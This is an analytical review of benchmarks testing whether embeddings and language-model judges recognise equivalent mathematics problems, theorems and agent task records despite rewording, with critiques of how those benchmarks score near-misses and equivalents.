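Researchers have separated wording from mathematics more strictly in tests on problems and theorems than in tests on solutions. The strictest tests set a reworded version of a problem against a near-copy of the original with different mathematics. These tests are useful evidence about embeddings and judges if recognising equivalent problems is similar enough to recognising that two solutions share a method.

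### How MathNet disguises a problem

Wen, Zainal and colleagues (2026), in *MathNet*, collected 30,676 olympiad problems from 47 countries and used some of them to build a retrieval test, MathNet-Retrieve. For each selected problem, Google's Gemini-3-flash wrote equivalent versions at three levels of disguise, along with several near-misses. Gemini-3-flash and GPT-5 then checked for equivalence, and the researchers kept only the pairs on which both models agreed. These are the versions of one problem from the 2024 shortlist for the International Mathematical Olympiad:

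| Version | What it asks or changes |
|---|---|
| Original | Find all positive integers n such that, for every divisor d of n, d + 1 divides n or is prime |
| Light disguise | Different letters, with the two conditions in the opposite order |
| Medium disguise | "n ≡ 0 (mod d + 1)" for "d + 1 divides n", and "has exactly two divisors" for "is prime" |
| Heavy disguise | A theatre manager arranges n seats in a grid and considers rows with one more seat |
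| Near-miss | For every d whose square divides n + 1, d − 1 must divide n or d + 1 must be prime |

The embedding model gets the original as a query and ranks a collection of 117,088 problems, which includes the disguised versions and near-misses of every query. Only one level of disguise counts as correct at a time. The table shows how often the correct version came first, and how often the heavily disguised one reached the top ten:

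| Embedding model | Light, first | Medium, first | Heavy, first | Heavy, top ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 14.8% | 2.9% | 0.01% | 36.9% |
| gemini-embedding-001 | 11.4% | 2.5% | 0.01% | 53.7% |
| text-embedding-3-large | 6.8% | 1.6% | 0.00% | 15.6% |

The best two models ranked the correct version first about 5% of the time, averaged over the three levels. Wen and colleagues attribute the low rate to superficial overlap in wording. This is plausible, but these figures don't show which problems the models ranked first instead.

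### Near-misses in first place

Rashid and Kellis examined the winners for 500 queries, using gemini-embedding-001 and Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Lee and colleagues also used Qwen3-Embedding-8B on solutions. One passage of Rashid and Kellis's paper describes the queries as the disguised texts, but in their worked example the query is the original and the target is a disguised version, as in *MathNet*.

| Embedding model | Disguise | First | Top five | Top ten |
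|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | Light | 12.2% | 89.8% | 97.6% |
| Gemini | Heavy | 0.0% | 10.0% | 55.4% |
| Qwen | Light | 8.6% | 86.8% | 95.2% |
| Qwen | Heavy | 0.0% | 2.8% | 21.0% |

When a model failed to rank the correct version first, it ranked one of the query's own near-misses first in 84% to 98% of cases, depending on the model and disguise. In at least 95% of all failures, the top-ranked item also had a higher word-overlap score with the query than the correct version did.

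One query asks for which positive integers n the inequality √(x − 1) + √(x − 2) + … + √(x − n) < x holds for every real x ≥ n. The top candidates were:

| Rank | Cosine similarity | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.860 | Near-miss with > in place of < |
| 2 | 0.840 | Near-miss with a product in place of the sum |
| 3 | 0.831 | Medium disguise |
| 4 | 0.821 | Light disguise, with n renamed m and the sum written with Σ |
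| 5 | 0.816 | Near-miss with cube roots in place of square roots |
| 6–10 | 0.75–0.79 | Unrelated problems |

The heavily disguised version isn't in the top ten at all, so at least five unrelated problems ranked above it.

However, the 0.0% for heavy disguise overstates the failure. A heavily disguised version can come first only if it ranks above the light and medium versions of the same problem, which are also equivalent to the query. An embedding that ranked all three equivalents above every near-miss, but was slightly affected by wording, would usually put the heavy version third and still score close to 0%. Some equivalent version came first for 74 of the 500 queries (14.8%) with the Gemini embeddings and for 50 (10.0%) with the Qwen embeddings, but the heavy-disguise score counts all of these as misses.

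The top-five figures are better evidence. If the heavy version is outside the top five, at least five candidates rank above it, and only two of them can be the light and medium versions. So for 90% of queries with the Gemini embeddings and 97% with the Qwen embeddings, at least three candidates that weren't versions of the same problem ranked above it, which competition between equivalents can't explain.

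Small differences in similarity also make the rankings fragile. Rashid and Kellis ran the same Qwen model through two services, which produced slightly different vectors for the same text (average cosine similarity 0.9947). Most results barely changed, but with heavy disguise, 17 queries had the correct version in the top ten only with one service, and one query only with the other. Most of the distances between solutions that Ju and colleagues measured were also small, below 0.04, so anyone reporting such distances should record which service produced the vectors.

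### Three judges and the same ten candidates

Rashid and Kellis next gave the ten highest-ranked candidates to a language model and asked it to pick the one that uses the same technique as the query. They measured how much of the gap between first-place and top-ten accuracy the model closed. For light disguise and the Gemini embeddings, first-place accuracy is 12.2% and top-ten accuracy is 97.6%. A judge that closes 58.1% of that gap raises first-place accuracy to about 62%.

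Three judges received a prompt that asked only for the number of the chosen candidate. The table gives the share of the gap closed, first with the Gemini embeddings and then with the Qwen embeddings. The light-disguise range for the Gemini judge comes from its reported ratio to Haiku.

| Judge | Light disguise | Heavy disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 58.1% and 63.3% | 5.4% and 6.7% |
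| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Roughly 20% to 35% | 44.4% and 41.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 10.1% and 12.0% | 10.5% and 18.1% |

All three judges did better than the embeddings at both levels of disguise, so language models can recover some of the mathematics that embeddings miss. But the judges' order changed completely between the two levels, with Haiku going from best under light disguise to worst under heavy disguise.

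Rashid and Kellis interpret Haiku's drop as a weakness with heavier disguises, but their scoring suggests another explanation. Both levels use the same query and collection and differ only in which version counts as correct, so the judge should get the same ten candidates each time. If it also makes the same choice each time, it can't be right at both levels. With the Gemini embeddings, Haiku chose the lightly disguised version for about 62% of queries, so it could then be right on the heavily disguised version for at most about 38%. Even a judge that recognises every equivalent would score low on heavy disguise if it picked the most obvious one.

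The prompt makes this problem worse because it tells the judge that exactly one candidate uses the same technique, although the list can contain all three equivalents. A judge that picks the light version when the heavy one is the target gets no credit for a correct answer.

This may also explain the mixed effect of step-by-step reasoning. When Rashid and Kellis told the Gemini judge to reason before answering, the share of the gap it closed under light disguise roughly doubled, to 44.7% and 55.4%. Under heavy disguise, the share fell to 22.7% and 26.7%. They suggest that reasoning leads the judge towards the most recognisable version, which it sometimes called "a direct restatement". If so, reasoning changed which equivalent the judge preferred and may not have affected its ability to tell equivalents from near-misses. Counting any equivalent as correct would show whether that ability changed.

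Some of the judges' success may come from memory. Combined with the Gemini embeddings, the Gemini judge improved first-place accuracy under heavy disguise by 19.8 percentage points more on problems from well-known competitions than on the rest (95% interval 6.7 to 33.2). The other five combinations of judge and embeddings also gained more on well-known problems, but only by 1.4 to 8.1 points, and each interval included zero.

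That is weak evidence of memorisation in general. Only 57 of the 500 problems came from the well-known competitions, and these may differ from the others in difficulty or style. A Gemini model also wrote the disguises, which might give a Gemini judge an advantage. The judge's explanations included genuine reasoning about techniques, such as finding a quantity that stays the same modulo 9. Repeating the test on problems written after the judges were trained would separate memorisation from reasoning. Using new problems also makes sense when testing how judges compare solutions, since a judge may remember the published solutions to a famous problem.

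Rashid and Kellis also tested whether seeing the correct match helps a model solve the query. DeepSeek-v4-flash attempted 210 problems with no extra material, with a similar-looking but unrelated problem, and with the correct match and its solution. It solved 67% to 70% of them in each condition. On the 127 problems where it finished its answer in all three conditions, it was right more than 97% of the time. Most of its errors came from running out of space before it finished, which a matching problem couldn't fix, so the experiment doesn't show whether correct matches would help on problems the model finds hard.

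### Household tasks with different objects

Rashid and Kellis repeated the test on a very different kind of text. Krishnan (2025), in *A Benchmark for Procedural Memory Retrieval in Language Agents*, used 336 records of AI agents performing chores in ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of a household. Krishnan found that embeddings worked well on familiar objects but much worse on new ones. Embeddings of summaries with the object names removed were more stable.

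In the version by Rashid and Kellis, the query is an instruction such as "Place a remote control on the sofa". The records fall into six types of task, including simple placement, heating something and then placing it, and examining something in the light. A record is a correct match if it has the same type of task as the query but involves a different object. A stricter rule also requires a different destination. Here are the first-place results for 118 queries:

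| What counts as a match | Chance | Qwen | Gemini | MiniLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same task, any object | 16.9% | 75.4% | 74.6% | 50.0% |
| Same task, different object | 15.3% | 17.8% | 15.3% | 9.3% |
| Same task, different object and destination | 14.1% | 11.0% | 8.5% | 6.8% |

Rashid and Kellis conclude from the last row that shared words steer the embeddings away from correct matches, but for Gemini and Qwen the gap could be due to chance. The Gemini figure corresponds to 10 of 118 queries, with a 95% interval of roughly 5% to 15%, and the interval for Qwen is higher. Only the interval for MiniLM, a small older model, lies wholly below the chance level.

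The first row also complicates the conclusion. With the two stronger models, the top record had the right type of task about 75% of the time, so these models did retrieve the right procedure. Those records usually also had the same object as the query, and the stricter rules count such records as wrong. Rashid and Kellis could have tested whether the embeddings rank a matching object above a matching procedure by removing every record that shares both with the query. The top record could then match the query's object or its procedure, but not both.

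The sign of the lexical control shows whether shared words favour right or wrong answers. On lightly disguised mathematics problems, the control widened the gap by 9.1% with the Gemini embeddings and 4.8% with the Qwen embeddings. On household tasks, it closed 26% to 36% of the gap, which surprised Rashid and Kellis. A version that compared only verbs, such as "heat" and "clean", produced most of this improvement on the 40 queries where they tried it, while a version that compared the other content words did little. The verbs identify the type of task, so word overlap helps here.

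Part of the improvement may come from a difference in the text used. The embeddings compared each instruction with a whole record, including all the observations and actions, but the control compared it only with the short task description at the top. A fair comparison would give the embeddings the same short descriptions. The two mathematics scores don't have this problem because both used the full text of each problem.

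A judge's score on one set of texts is a poor guide to its score on another. GLM did worse than the Gemini judge in mathematics but better on household tasks, where it closed 69% to 76% of the gap, compared with 43% to 59% for Gemini and 44% to 48% for Haiku. Gemini's score also varied with phrasing. With the two stronger embedding models, it closed about 62% of the gap on 40 queries that people had paraphrased, but only 37% to 40% on 78 queries with template phrasing.

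Many of the judges' errors were again correct answers to the question in the prompt. For the instruction about the remote control, GLM chose a record of an agent putting a remote control in an armchair. The record matched the instruction's procedure, and the prompt told the judge to disregard objects, but the scoring required a different object. Such choices made up 72% to 88% of the judges' errors. If they counted as correct, the judges would have been right on 83% to 94% of the queries.

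### One statement in two fields

A theorem can have equivalent forms in two branches of mathematics that share hardly any vocabulary. *Does My Embedding Reflect That A = B?* introduced MELD, a dataset of 270 pairs of such equivalent forms. It has 30 pairs for each of nine combinations of fields, such as graph theory with linear algebra and measure theory with probability.

One pair defines the identity map in set theory and in category theory. In set theory, it sends each element to itself. In category theory, which describes objects through the arrows between them, it is an arrow that leaves any other arrow unchanged when the two are combined. The second definition gives the first when the objects are sets, but it also applies to many other objects. Some pairs may therefore match a statement with its generalisation rather than an exact equivalent. The same could happen with vector spaces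 and modules, because every vector space is a module but not every module is a vector space.

The researchers used each of the 540 statements as a query and ranked the others by similarity. The best existing model, Octen-Embedding-8B, ranked the equivalent statement first for 25.0% of queries and in the top ten for 77.4%. For Qwen3-Embedding-8B, the figures were 17.0% and 63.0%. Random ranking would put the right statement first about 0.2% of the time, so the models detect something beyond the field. But statements about vector spaces and statements about modules still formed separate clusters when plotted.

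MELD doesn't contain near-misses for individual statements, so errors on it are harder to interpret than errors on MathNet-Retrieve. If two statements about vector spaces are matched as closest, the reason may be their shared vocabulary or their related mathematics.

To reduce the influence of vocabulary, the researchers trained two new models, called MathLeap, on 118,334 statements from mathlib, a large library of mathematics written in Lean. Each statement came with an informal description and two formal versions, and about 85% also had a rephrased description, often with different variable names. Training brings the vectors for two versions of one statement together and pushes away the vectors for other statements. For one pair of versions with vectors a and b, it reduces

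loss = −log(exp(20 · cos(a, b)) / Σ exp(20 · cos(a, c)))

where the sum runs over b and the vectors c of other statements in the same training batch. The loss is small when a is much closer to b than to the rest.

| Model | MELD, first | MELD, top ten | Duplicate questions | Lean premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 17.0% | 63.0% | 0.859 | 0.136 |
| MathLeap version of it | 27.2% | 78.0% | 0.821 | 0.103 |
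| Octen-Embedding-8B | 25.0% | 77.4% | 0.855 | 0.143 |
| MathLeap version of it | 28.9% | 77.2% | 0.816 | 0.103 |

The last two columns use nDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that gives more credit for relevant results near the top. The first is for finding duplicate questions on MathOverflow, a website for research mathematicians, and the second is for finding statements useful at a given point in a Lean proof.

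The gain on MELD is large for the Qwen model but small for Octen (21 more queries out of 540), and Octen's gain disappears in the top ten. Training made both models worse at the other two tasks. The researchers suspect that it made them too specialised, since it included no informal questions or unfinished proofs. Solutions to competition problems also differ from the training data, so a MathLeap model could well be worse than its base model at comparing them.

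The researchers also tried adding statements that looked like the originals but had different, often false, content. These near-misses made the results worse, so the researchers left them out. This counts against training an embedding on both rewrite pairs and matched-wording pairs, but doesn't rule it out, because a small language model wrote the near-misses and a false theorem is a different kind of example from a correct solution that uses another method.

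### When a near-miss keeps the method

The prompt that produced the texts in MathNet-Retrieve called for equivalents "solvable by the same method" and near-misses that change the strategy. But the check that Wen and colleagues describe covers only whether pairs are equivalent, and two problems that are not equivalent can still have the same method.

The square-root example includes both cases. The original can be solved with the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means, which gives √(x − k) ≤ (x − k + 1)/2. For n = 2, the two bounds add up to x − 1/2, so the problem's inequality holds. It also holds for n = 1, but it fails for n = 3 at x = 4 and for every larger n at x = n, so the answer is 1 and 2.

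The near-miss with cube roots is solved by the same method, but its answer changes to n = 1, 2 and 3. The inequality between means gives ∛(x − k) ≤ (x − k + 2)/3. For n = 3, the three bounds add up to exactly x, and the cube roots can't all equal their bounds, so the problem's inequality holds. It also holds for n = 1 and n = 2. It fails for n = 4 at x = 5, and for every larger n at x = n.

Reversing the inequality does change the method. At x = n², each of the n square roots is less than n, so their sum is less than n² = x. The reversed inequality therefore fails for every n, and the proof doesn't need a bound from the inequality between means.

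A judge looking for the same technique could reasonably choose the cube-root problem, but the answer key would mark that choice as wrong. An embedding might even rank the problem highly because of its method. Some failures on MathNet-Retrieve are therefore not failures to recognise methods, and nobody has reported how many. Labelling the method of each near-miss in a random sample would give an estimate.

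Such labels would need care. In *MATH-Perturb*, graduate students edited each of 279 problems into two new versions, one that the original method could still solve and one meant to need a new method. One original problem asks for the probability that three people chosen at random from ten around a table sit together. Its solution counts the groups by their middle person and gets 10/120 = 1/12. In the latter version of this problem, the three speak in a set order, and the second speaker must sit next to both of the others. Counting by the middle person still works, with ten choices for the second speaker and two orders for the neighbours, and gives 20/720 = 1/36. Many people would call this the same method with one extra step.

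In that study, embedding search found the original problem almost equally well after either kind of edit. The researchers used each edited problem to search for its original among all 279 and averaged 1 divided by the original's rank. The score was 0.995 when the method still worked and 0.986 when it didn't. Both kinds of edit therefore left the problem recognisable. But the other 278 candidates were different problems, so even an embedding that captured every change of method might have ranked the original first.

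Wen and colleagues have a separate category, "resonance", for different problems that share an idea or proof strategy. Resonance is closer than equivalence to what a strategy judge has to recognise, but MathNet-Retrieve tests only equivalence. They use their 35 expert-chosen resonant pairs in another experiment, which tests whether a related problem helps a model find a solution.

*SABER-Math* (Georgiev, Drencheva and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing for shared methods. For each of 1,000 problems, embedding models rank 150 others by relevance, which includes shared concepts and solution techniques. A language model sets the reference order by repeatedly choosing the more relevant of two candidates. Embeddings trained for reasoning tasks did best, although all models struggled with algebra and calculus. This suggests that the choice of embedding matters. However, relevance also includes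 topic, and half of the candidates came from a search for shared words in summaries of the solutions, so a model could succeed partly by matching vocabulary.

### When equivalent statements need different methods

MELD has the reverse problem. Restating a theorem in another field keeps its meaning, but Lee and colleagues count a change of mathematical tools or viewpoint as a new method.

The tangent problem has a small example. These two statements are equivalent:

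- The polynomial x² − x − c has a double root.
- The line y = x + c meets the parabola y = x² at a point where the parabola has slope 1.

Text A relies on the first statement and Text B on the second. An embedding that performed perfectly on a test like MELD would place the two statements together, removing the difference that separates the two methods. Better performance on MELD could therefore increase false merges between solutions. It might also reduce false splits, because the MathLeap training included rephrased and renamed versions of the same statement. Only a test with pairs prone to each error would show whether fewer false splits make up for more false merges.

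Equivalence between whole problems is an even weaker guide to whether solutions use the same method. Solutions A and B answer the same problem, so a measure that recognised only the problem would treat them as identical. A measure could therefore score well on MathNet-Retrieve without being able to tell apart two solutions to the same problem.

When wording and mathematics conflict in a problem statement, current embeddings usually reflect the wording more than the mathematics. This includes embeddings from a model that Lee and colleagues found to be sensitive to rewording in solutions. Embeddings would therefore probably also merge some pairs of solutions that use different methods but have matched wording. How often they would do so is harder to predict, because solutions contain steps and named theorems that problem statements lack, and these provide more evidence about the method.

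The inference for judges is weaker. A judge comparing solutions can read the method from the text instead of having to work out how to solve each problem, so its task may be easier than comparing problems. But the judges in the retrieval tests only had to choose among ten candidates. They didn't have to decide whether two texts were different enough to count as separate methods, and mistakes in that decision produce false splits and false merges.
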